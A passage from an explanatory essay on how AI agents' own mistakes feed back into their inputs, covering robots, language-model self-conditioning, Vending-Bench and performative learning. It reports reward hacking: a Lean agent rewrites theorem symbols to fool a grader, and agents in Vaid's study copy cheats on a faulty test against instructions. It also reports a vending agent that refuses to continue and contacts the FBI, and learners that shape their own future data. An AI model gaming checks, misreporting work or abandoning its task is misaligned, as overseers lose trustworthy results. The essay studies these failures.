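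The newest of these methods estimates how long the agent will need to reach its goal. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a direct route that takes 10 time steps but crosses ice. Half the time the agent falls through and stays stuck until the run ends at step 50. The direct route takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, while a detour takes 20. A planner that measures only distance to the goal may choose the ice, because an agent stuck in a hole can be close to the goal.

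The planner samples eight possible futures for each plan and averages the estimated times. These estimates must depend on direction, because falling into the hole takes one step, and a fall would hardly matter if climbing out also took one step. Training raises the estimated time between random pairs of states unless the recordings contain a short route between them. No recording shows an agent climbing out of the hole, so the estimated time for getting out becomes long without anyone having to label the fall as a failure.

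On nine simulated tasks, the planner reached its goal in 66.8% of runs on average, compared with 45.4% for an existing planner that used the same predictive model. A simpler version scored each plan as a fixed sequence of actions. On four tasks where the irreversible outcome was the main difficulty, it succeeded in 88.9% of runs with the directional estimate and 61.1% with one that ignored direction. But on a task that involved pushing a block around a pit, the full planner succeeded in only 13.5% of runs, compared with 37.5% for the existing planner. The full planner looked only five steps ahead, which was usually too short for the safe route. Chowdhury and colleagues also used the simulator's record of the agent's position to find situations near the hazard and give them extra weight in training, so the method still required some knowledge of where the hazard was.

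Chowdhury and colleagues' planner and Grinsztajn and colleagues' estimator both treat the lack of a recorded way back as evidence that none exists, so they are overcautious where a way back exists but nobody has taken it. Accidents missing from the data are a more serious problem, because the estimators are themselves trained networks and have little basis for assessing a collision unlike any in their training data.

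### A power cut and a warehouse fire

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo operates driverless taxis. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several of the taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday and made so many requests that a backlog formed. Some cars waited longer for a response and added to the congestion. The same procedure had worked in smaller outages. Waymo paused the service, had the cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began giving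 the cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

The power cut was an external change, but the fleet caused some of the congestion itself, at least compared with a policy that crosses dark junctions safely without sending requests. A cautious stop by one car may do little harm, but many cars stopping at once can block streets, so stopping is less useful as a fallback. Waymo names the outage and the failed traffic lights as the main causes of the gridlock and gives no figure for its own contribution. It also does not report whether it trained the driving system by reinforcement learning, or whether the congestion led to further requests, as a self-sustaining cascade would require.

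In the other case, three robots collided on 16 July 2021 on the grid of a warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where the online grocer Ocado fulfils orders. The collision caused a fire, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that about 800 staff left the building and about 100 firefighters attended. They brought the fire under control more than 13 hours after the first call.

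Nobody was injured, and the site was operating again two days later. Ocado Group says its fire protection measures, many of them introduced after a 2019 safety review, limited the damage to less than 1% of the grid. The case shows that a collision between warehouse robots can lead to much greater harm than the collision itself. But Ocado does not explain why the robots collided, whether they were in an unfamiliar state beforehand, or whether their control system used reinforcement learning.

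## Language-model agents that act on their own earlier mistakes

A language-model agent changes its later inputs mainly by writing, whereas a warehouse robot does so by moving around and knocking things over. A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when a program runs it repeatedly, carries out the commands it writes, such as a web search or a file edit, and adds the results to its context, the text it reads before it writes again. The context also contains the model's earlier answers, plans and notes, so the agent writes much of the state it uses to choose its next action. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, describe how an invented fact can become a wrong command and then influence later steps.

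Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, which resembles behaviour cloning. Developers then train many of them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and gives the model practice in continuing its own text.

### A running sum with planted errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. They gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If "alarm" stands for 88 and "coach" for −31, the correct totals are 88 and then 57. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and in the main experiments the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning first.

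The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If a model is right with a constant probability p at each turn, the number of turns it can complete without a mistake in a share s of runs is

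$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If an agent has a probability p = 0.99 of avoiding a mistake on each turn, about half of all runs would go 69 turns without one. If half of all runs go only 15 turns without a mistake, p averages about 0.955.

Single-turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues compared each new total with the model's own previous one, so a correct addition to a wrong total still counted as correct. The fall therefore came from new mistakes. Either the growing length of the context or the earlier mistakes in it could have caused them.

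To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share e of which were wrong. Let A₁ be the accuracy at turn 1 and A₁₀₀(e) the accuracy at turn 100 after such a history. The total loss of accuracy is then

$$A_1 - A_{100}(e) = \underbrace{A_1 - A_{100}(0)}_{\text{context length}} + \underbrace{A_{100}(0) - A_{100}(e)}_{\text{self-conditioning}}$$

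Models lose accuracy over many turns partly because the context grows longer, which affects them even when every earlier answer is correct. They also lose accuracy through what Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, the tendency to make more mistakes after seeing one's own. Larger models lost less accuracy to context length, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. Their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, so scale did not remove self-conditioning.

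Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text makes more mistakes after a history full of them because further mistakes are a likely continuation. The car that kept braking because its own last action was one of its inputs had a similar problem. In the two-state chain, the error rate in the familiar state was fixed, but here it rises with past errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the error rate at each turn is ε₀ + βf, where f is the share of earlier turns that were wrong. With ε₀ = 0.01 and β = 0.5, the expected share of errors is 1.9% after 100 turns and approaches 2%. With β = 0.9, it is 4.1% after 100 turns and rises slowly towards 10%.

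Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to complete the task rather than produce likely continuations, or that deleting their earlier reasoning from the context may have helped. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, although realistic mistakes are hard to plant in written reasoning. Prompting models to check earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because the checks filled the context and contained mistakes of their own.

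A Gemma3 model with 12 billion parameters also stayed accurate for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in its history. This works for a running sum because the last total contains everything the model needs from the past, but an agent that repairs software may need a decision from hundreds of steps earlier.

In 2025, reasoning also greatly increased how many words a model could process in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Even the very large DeepSeek-V3 could process at most six words without reasoning, while GPT-5 reached 2,176 with it and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432.

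The running sum is artificial, so Sinha and colleagues also reviewed another group's annotated failures from three more realistic tests. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because people can often disagree about whether a step in such tasks was a mistake and what caused it.

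### A wrong count that persists

A false entry in the context can also make later answers wrong without causing any new mistakes. If a model's count is 10 too high and it correctly adds 1 at every step, the count stays 10 too high. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested this directly with a task that scored several skills separately in the same run. Sinha and colleagues had tested lookup and addition separately, but their main score combined both with keeping track of the total.

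Serval ran Qwen3-8B without reasoning on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of processing the record. In 20 runs, the rate of first errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, and its accuracy in copying and addition stayed roughly stable. In most of the late errors, the model either missed a duplicate of a record from 150 or 300 steps earlier or reported a new code as a duplicate.

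In another set of 20 runs, Serval added 10 to one of the model's counts at about step 100. The wrong count persisted in every run, partly because the task required the model to carry its previous count forward. When an exact reminder of the true count came before each later record, the model returned to the right count in all 20 runs, usually after one step.

Counting was also easy to disrupt. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the model lost count in all 20 runs of 400 steps. A list of the codes already seen reduced errors with duplicates but disrupted the count in every run. The next table shows how well reminders helped the model keep count despite the irrelevant text in runs of 200 steps.

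| Text before each record | Runs with a counting error | Share of all counts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant text and a neutral sentence as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Irrelevant text and one reminder after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |
| Irrelevant text and a reminder every time | 0 of 20 | 0% |

After a single reminder, the count stayed right until the end in only four of the 15 runs that had gone wrong. The reminders also came from a program that always had the true count. An agent in ordinary use would need a similarly reliable source outside its own notes, such as a database query. The experiment covers one small non-reasoning model, so it is weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

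### The delivery that had not arrived

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) observed such failures in a longer and less artificial task. Their company, Andon Labs, had language-model agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, ordered stock by email and instructed a second agent to fill the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and every model had runs that went badly wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

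Many of these failures began on the morning of a delivery date that a supplier had given by email. The agent acted as if the goods had already arrived, although they might come later in the day. The second agent then reported that it couldn't find them. Waiting a few hours and checking again would have solved the problem, but the agents often responded to the error message with actions that made things worse.

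In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent sent emails about a system failure and then declared the business closed. The business was still open, and the simulation kept charging the daily fee. With its own closure notice in the context, the agent called the fee theft, wrote to the FBI and refused to continue, although no money had gone missing. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began describing its commands in ordinary sentences instead of issuing them in the required format, and it issued no valid command for about 1,300 messages. That resembles self-conditioning, but nobody tested the cause by editing the history.

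Some agents did recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared the business a failure early in one run. Hundreds of messages later, it noticed from an email's date that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them, and it resumed sales.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents failed because their memory was full. Most runs limited the context to the latest 30,000 tokens, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after reaching that limit. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. In tests with GPT-4o mini, a larger context led to worse results. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding about shorter histories, but each setting had only five runs.

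Newer models do much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. A summary page, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, lists average final balances of $7,204 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $6,144 for GPT-5.4. It also reports that the best models used their tools consistently throughout the run. In 2025, every model's tool use had declined over time.

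*AutoVend* (October 2026) introduced a test with 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse, where restocking visits cost money and orders take time to arrive. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a simple rule-based stock-control program. A low score may reflect poor planning as much as the agent's response to its earlier mistakes.

### A workaround that spread

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports a 2026 case in which a coding agent ran into a fault and made the situation worse. The agents were writing mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. One agent submitted an expression with nested parentheses, and the grading program cut it short, which broke the check. The agent worked around the fault and then discovered a larger gap in the grader. The agent could redefine the symbols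 in a theorem so that the statement became trivially true while its text stayed the same.

The agent saved this discovery in its notes for future runs. The platform also automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents that looked there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. As with the moved shelf, the original fault came from outside the agent, but an agent that reported the broken check and stopped would not have added fraudulent proofs to the library.

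### Agents that supply each other's inputs

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the test and told them to report a problem they could not solve as specified. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether an automatic check had accepted the code.

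Most experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In live teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of that difference may come from the problems, since a problem that makes one agent likely to cheat may do the same to its teammates. In a cleaner comparison using planted records, 44% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 96% did when it contained one. The 44% is high because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, adding only that sentence raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68.

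Agents copied an accepted cheat in 72 of 84 cases when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt, and in all 84 when it presented the same code as a teammate's. A teammate's cheat is an outside change for a single agent, but it is the agent's own doing if the whole team counts as the agent, as with the robot fleet.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Agents can still read a rejected cheat's code, which passes the faulty test. Warnings from an honest agent in the team chat worked best before the record labelled the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat did not have that label, and 82% if it did.

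Starting with a fresh context reduced the effect of an earlier cheat. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents. Every agent saw the work of six neighbours, and none of the code was labelled. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

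Susceptibility varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, so the results do not show how often cheating starts to spread in ordinary use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds signs of a similar spread in real incidents, but notes that the agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

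### Agents now complete longer tasks

Language-model agents can now finish much longer tasks than before, which suggests that their mistakes do not always lead to more mistakes. The evaluation organisation METR measures this progress with a time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines that length as the time a human expert would need. METR reported in January 2026 that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that the abilities of public models in AI research and development were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

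Sinha and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how low the error rate per step must be for a longer horizon. Suppose one step corresponds to a minute of human work and any mistake ruins the task. At 50% success, a one-hour horizon allows an error rate of about 1.1% per step, and a 24-hour horizon allows about 0.05%. The model with the 24-hour horizon would have a horizon of only about 21 minutes at 99% success.

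The horizons are uncertain. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that systematic errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The tasks may also be tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates at 80% success with internal company data. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's.

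The trend is still strong evidence that the failures of 2025 were not a fixed limit. It does not show whether agents now make fewer mistakes or correct more of them, because a time horizon measures only whether the agent completed the task. An agent that rarely makes mistakes but never recovers from them could have the same horizon as one that makes many but usually notices them in time to recover.

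## Is the loop harder to handle than a change from outside?

Language-model agents now finish long tasks despite mistakes along the way, so perhaps an agent that creates its own anomalies is no harder to handle than a moved shelf. The argument that it is harder goes as follows:

1. Engineers can reweight old data to match new conditions, but only if they know which states the corrected policy will visit, and that depends on the correction.
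2. They can retrain on new data instead, but the retrained policy changes the data again.
3. A learner can sometimes gain by changing its own data. It has no such influence over a change that would have come anyway.
4. When the agent and the world change together, engineers can't easily tell which of them caused the trouble.
5. A self-generated anomaly is therefore harder to handle than an equally large change from outside.

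Each premise holds in some settings, but several also apply to outside changes. Engineers also have some advantages in handling changes the agent causes that they don't have with outside changes.

### Reweighting old data

Suppose engineers have recordings from an old distribution of states, p, and want to know the average cost c under a new distribution, q. Importance weighting lets them reuse the recordings by counting some states more heavily than others:

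$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[c(s)] \;=\; \sum_s p(s)\,\frac{q(s)}{p(s)}\,c(s) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}\big[w(s)\,c(s)\big], \qquad w(s)=\frac{q(s)}{p(s)}$$

The weight w(s) is the density ratio for state s, so a state that is twice as common under the new distribution as under the old one counts double. The equation holds only if the old distribution includes every state that contributes to the new cost.

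In the three-cell aisle, suppose the recordings come from the flawless shuttle and the new policy is the faulty one. Each step in cell 3 carries a penalty of 1, and steps elsewhere carry none.

| Cell | Share in the recordings | Share under the new policy | Weight | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 | undefined | 1 |

The true average cost is 0.10. Every recorded step had a cost of 0, so the reweighted estimate is 0, and it would still be 0 if a step in cell 3 had a cost of a million. If 1% of the recorded steps were in cell 3, their weight would be 10 and the estimate would be right on average, but noisy. With independent samples, engineers would need about 11 times as many recorded steps as steps from the new policy to get the same precision.

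Old recordings lack states caused by outside changes, such as moved shelves, as well as states the robot causes, such as fallen goods. With the loop, the importance weights needed for training also depend on the policy that training produces. If a warehouse repaints its floors, the engineers of an image classifier can photograph them once, estimate the weights and retrain, because the classifier's new answers don't change the photographs. A robot's policy affects which states the robot visits, so the target distribution q is the state visitation distribution of the trained policy, and every candidate policy needs its own weights.

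Engineers can get round this if they know how likely the old policy was to take each action. The probability of a whole run is a product of action probabilities, which belong to the policy, and transition probabilities, which belong to the environment. When they divide the probability of a run under the new policy π′ by its probability under the old policy π, the environment's part cancels:

$$\frac{P(\text{run} \mid \pi')}{P(\text{run} \mid \pi)} \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi'(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

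They can therefore weight old runs without any samples from the new policy. An outside change in the transition probabilities would not cancel, and they would need new data to estimate the new probabilities. In this respect, the agent's own change is easier to correct for.

The method is practical only for short runs or similar policies. If the old policy chose between two moves at random and the new one is deterministic, only about one old run in a million matches the new policy for 20 steps, and that run gets a weight of about a million. If the old policy never took an action that the new policy requires, no run matches.

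### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. Retraining then repeats one step, in which ℓ is the loss, a measure of prediction error:

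$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Each retrained model is the best one for the data that the previous model produced. A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that it produces itself, so retraining returns the same model.

Suppose a warehouse program predicts how many seconds a robot needs to cross a junction, and makes other robots wait that long. The waiting robots slow down later crossings, so a prediction of θ seconds leads to a true average of 10 + kθ seconds, where k is the strength of this feedback. If the program minimises squared error, each retraining sets θ to the latest average. The table compares two values of k with an outside change that sets the average to 20 regardless of the prediction.

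| Number of retrainings | Prediction, k = 0.5 | Prediction, k = 1.2 | Prediction after an outside change to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | 20 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 20 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 | 20 |

One retraining corrects for the outside change. In the loop, with k = 0.5, each retraining halves the remaining error and the prediction approaches 20. With k = 1.2, each retraining increases the error by a fifth, from 10 seconds to 12 and then 14.4.

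Perdomo and colleagues' general condition for convergence is

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when either the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same stable model from any starting point. For squared error in the junction example, γ equals β and ε equals k, so the condition is k < 1.

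Convergence can fail without the condition, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives no guarantee if any of the underlying assumptions fails. But this is a worst-case condition, so convergence is also possible when it isn't met. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank with 18,357 real credit records, in which applicants adjusted three of ten features to look more creditworthy. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and diverged when they reacted strongly. A slower method that made one small correction per round also converged under weak reactions, although none of the tested strengths met the theoretical condition for that method.

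An outside change can also continue after the model is retrained. If outside causes raise the average crossing time by 2 seconds between each retraining and the next, the prediction is always 2 seconds behind. Perdomo and colleagues describe drift from arbitrary causes as the more general problem. They make their own problem tractable by assuming that the same model always produces the same data, which need not be true if something other than the model changes the data.

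### Settling down is not the same as doing well

A learner can sometimes reach stability even when the condition fails. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an example where the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most one half, and 0 otherwise. A learner that retrains only on the latest data alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever, but if it retrains on all the data so far, its predictions approach one half.

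Their general result concerns regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. If average regret shrinks towards zero, a random choice among all the models the learner has used becomes performatively stable, however the data change in response to those models. A single stable model may not exist or may be computationally hard to find. The result considerably weakens the second premise for prediction problems, because retraining can eventually reach a stable outcome.

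A stable model can still be a bad one. Suppose the junction program can't predict more than 100 seconds. With k = 1.2, it reaches this limit at the seventh retraining and stays there. Crossings then take 130 seconds on average, so 100 is the permitted prediction that fits the data best. But its error of 30 seconds is the largest any permitted prediction would produce, while a prediction of 0 would be only 10 seconds off. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that even under much better-behaved conditions, the only stable model can be the one with the highest loss on the data it produces.

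After an outside change, the best model to use is the one that best fits the new data, but in the loop engineers have to ask what the data would look like under models they haven't tried.

### When the policy changes the rules

A robot's mistakes often change which states it visits without changing what it should do in them. The best way to drive around a fallen box is the same whichever policy knocked it down, as long as the state includes the box. Retraining on such states adds to what the policy has learned without making the earlier lessons wrong. DAgger benefits from this because it keeps the expert's answers from every round.

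The best action does change if people or other machines adapt to the policy. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let both the transition probabilities and the rewards depend on the deployed policy. Their learner collects data with its current policy, finds the best policy for the resulting environment and deploys it. They prove that this process converges if the environment responds smoothly to policy changes and the learner's objective penalizes concentrating on a few states and actions, with a large enough penalty strength λ.

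With 25 states, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed rewards and a sensitivity of 0.01 in the transition probabilities, the formula requires a penalty λ above about 19 million, which would outweigh any ordinary reward. The penalty could be much smaller in the experiments, where one agent steered a shared vehicle through a grid world and other agents could overrule it by giving up some reward. With λ = 1, retraining failed to settle only when the other agents reacted too abruptly to the first agent's policy.

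Coverage matters here too, because the learner observes the changed environment only through the policy it has just deployed. Mandal and colleagues therefore assume that the best policy visits no state-action pair more than B times as often as the deployed policy does. The amount of data their guarantee requires grows with B², so a tenfold increase in B requires a hundred times as much data. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, extend the approach to much larger problems but still need a coverage condition.

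Farina and Perdomo's remedy of mixing models does not fully carry over to agents that take a sequence of actions. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proves this with a chain of stages. In warehouse terms, a robot must turn left or right at each of ten junctions, where one direction is safe and the other ends the run 20% of the time. The surroundings change in response to the policy, so that the direction it chooses less often becomes the safe one.

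Suppose the robot alternates between two policies that choose almost at random, one leaning very slightly left and the other right. It then passes each junction about 90% of the time and all ten 35% of the time. A slightly stronger lean to the left would help in half the runs as much as it hurt in the other half, so no small change is worthwhile. Mandal calls this local stability and proves that a learner can always reach it with a suitable mixture of policies. But in the environments that these two policies produce, always turning left would succeed every time in half the runs and 11% of the time in the other half, or 55% on average. The robot therefore seems to have a reason to switch, but if it did, the surroundings would respond and its success rate would fall to 11%.

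Mandal proves that every mixture of policies leaves an apparent improvement of this kind, in this case at least 6 percentage points. If an outside coin toss chose the safe direction before each run, the robot could always turn left and keep its 55%. The response to the robot's own policy removes that option, so the loop is clearly harder to handle in this case than a change from outside.

The loop is this hard to handle only when the environment responds strongly to the agent's policy. Mandal also proves that if policies can change the transition probabilities only slightly, a learner can reduce the remaining gap to a limit proportional to the size of that change. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a change of at most 0.001, the upper limit is 0.9 out of a maximum total reward of 10. With a change of 0.01, it is 9, which guarantees almost nothing. Mandal attributes the difficulty to changing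 transition probabilities, which make learning hard in general, so an outside opponent that keeps changing them can cause similar trouble.

An environment that responds slowly to the agent's policy adds another complication. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024), the environment depends on its own previous condition as well as on the policy, so data collected soon after a deployment may be misleading. One of the paper's methods deploys the same policy several times before retraining. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier work in this field sought stable policies, which could be worse than the best one available. Its goal is a method that finds the best one.

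### A learner that gains from changing its data

Krueger and colleagues tested whether a learner would change its own future data to improve its score when its designers didn't want it to. They built two very simple problems, which they call unit tests. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. A learner fails the test if it accepts a worse prediction now to make later ones easier.

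In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. The table gives its reward at each step.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the agent should maximize only the current reward and always defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test, because it gives up current reward to improve its own future inputs.

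Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning, in which one learning process adjusts another. It trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners in large populations often failed, even though the reward or loss had not changed. A learner that happened to improve its own future inputs scored better later, so the selection step copied it. Larger populations and more frequent selection led to more failures.

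The agent could also fail without meta-learning. When trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, it ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. Because the agent usually repeats its last action, most of its experience of cooperating follows cooperation and earns 0, while most of its experience of defecting follows defection and earns −0.5. The estimated value of cooperating can then be as high as that of defecting, even if the agent gives no weight to future rewards. This happened only with specially chosen starting conditions, and the agent always learned to defect without them.

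Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner collects the benefit of its investment. This reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary learners in both tests, and all the Q-learning runs passed. However, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were only ten learners and selection took place at every step.

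Context swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers whose interests matched what they saw used the service more. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. When the two methods were equally accurate, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, and it caused less at low accuracy. Context swapping had little effect on these changes. The copies of the environment drifted apart, so a learner that moved between them faced different readers each time. Krueger and colleagues built the influence on readers into the simulation, so the experiment shows how training can amplify that influence but doesn't measure how strong it is in real services.

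Evidence from deployed systems is harder to interpret. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept. A new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. It probably learned when not to make a suggestion, as its designers wanted. But acceptance would also rise if the system led programmers to write more predictable code, and these two figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

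The difference described in the third premise is real, because an outside change gives the agent no comparable incentive. It matters only if the change the agent causes raises the score used for training or selection. The robot in the shelf example gains nothing from fallen goods, but a robot scored on the share of accepted orders it completes could gain by blocking a difficult aisle if the warehouse then stopped sending orders there.

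### Separating the agent's effects from the world's

Suppose the junction program raises its prediction from 0 to 10 seconds and the average crossing time rises from 10 to 15. The program may have caused the whole increase, with k = 0.5, or traffic may have grown for outside reasons. The data fit both explanations equally well. To tell them apart, engineers can set the prediction back to 0. The average will return to 10 if the program caused the increase and stay at 15 if traffic did. A single switch can mislead them if traffic falls at the same time, so they need to switch back and forth many times.

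Such tests are called switchback experiments, and the ride-hailing company Lyft used them for a system that assigns drivers to passengers. Behdin and colleagues describe Lyft's 2021 deployment as the first documented case of such a system continuing to learn by reinforcement after release. Each match moves a driver, which changes the matches that are possible next. Demand also varies with the time of day, the season and events such as concerts. After extensive switchback experiments, Lyft released the system worldwide. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million.

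The fourth premise is therefore a reason to experiment, and in this case experiments were possible. They work best when the effects of a policy fade soon after a switch. If a robot has bent its wheel or broken a shelf, restoring the old policy won't repair the damage, so the policies are no longer compared from the same starting conditions. A company also can't alternate between policies if one of them might injure somebody.

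The engineers do not always need to know what caused a shift. Perdomo and colleagues note that practitioners commonly retrain on shifted data whatever the cause. This works when k = 0.5 but makes matters worse when k = 1.2, so the engineers need to know how strong the feedback is before they retrain again.

Behdin and colleagues go further and argue that agents which still receive a reward signal after deployment should never stop learning, because this lets them adapt to both kinds of change. They consider the agent's own influence the main challenge at Lyft, but only a background one for Cursor Tab and for robots trained in simulation. Theirs is a position paper, however, and in all three cases either most mistakes do little harm or engineers can test beforehand. Continual learning also preserves the retraining loop and the incentive to change the data, while a fixed policy removes both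 as long as nobody retrains it.

### What engineers can find out beforehand

An agent's own actions are recorded, whereas a change from outside, such as someone moving a shelf, may not be. With a good simulator, engineers can also run the policy to see where its mistakes lead, without having to imagine those mistakes first. Mandal and colleagues similarly note that the environment in their problem changes in response to the policy, not arbitrarily.

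If a particular chain of errors occurs once in 10,000 runs, engineers need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That many runs is feasible in many simulators but not in a real warehouse. The simulator also has to model accurately what happens after the errors, such as how goods fall and which way a damaged robot drifts.

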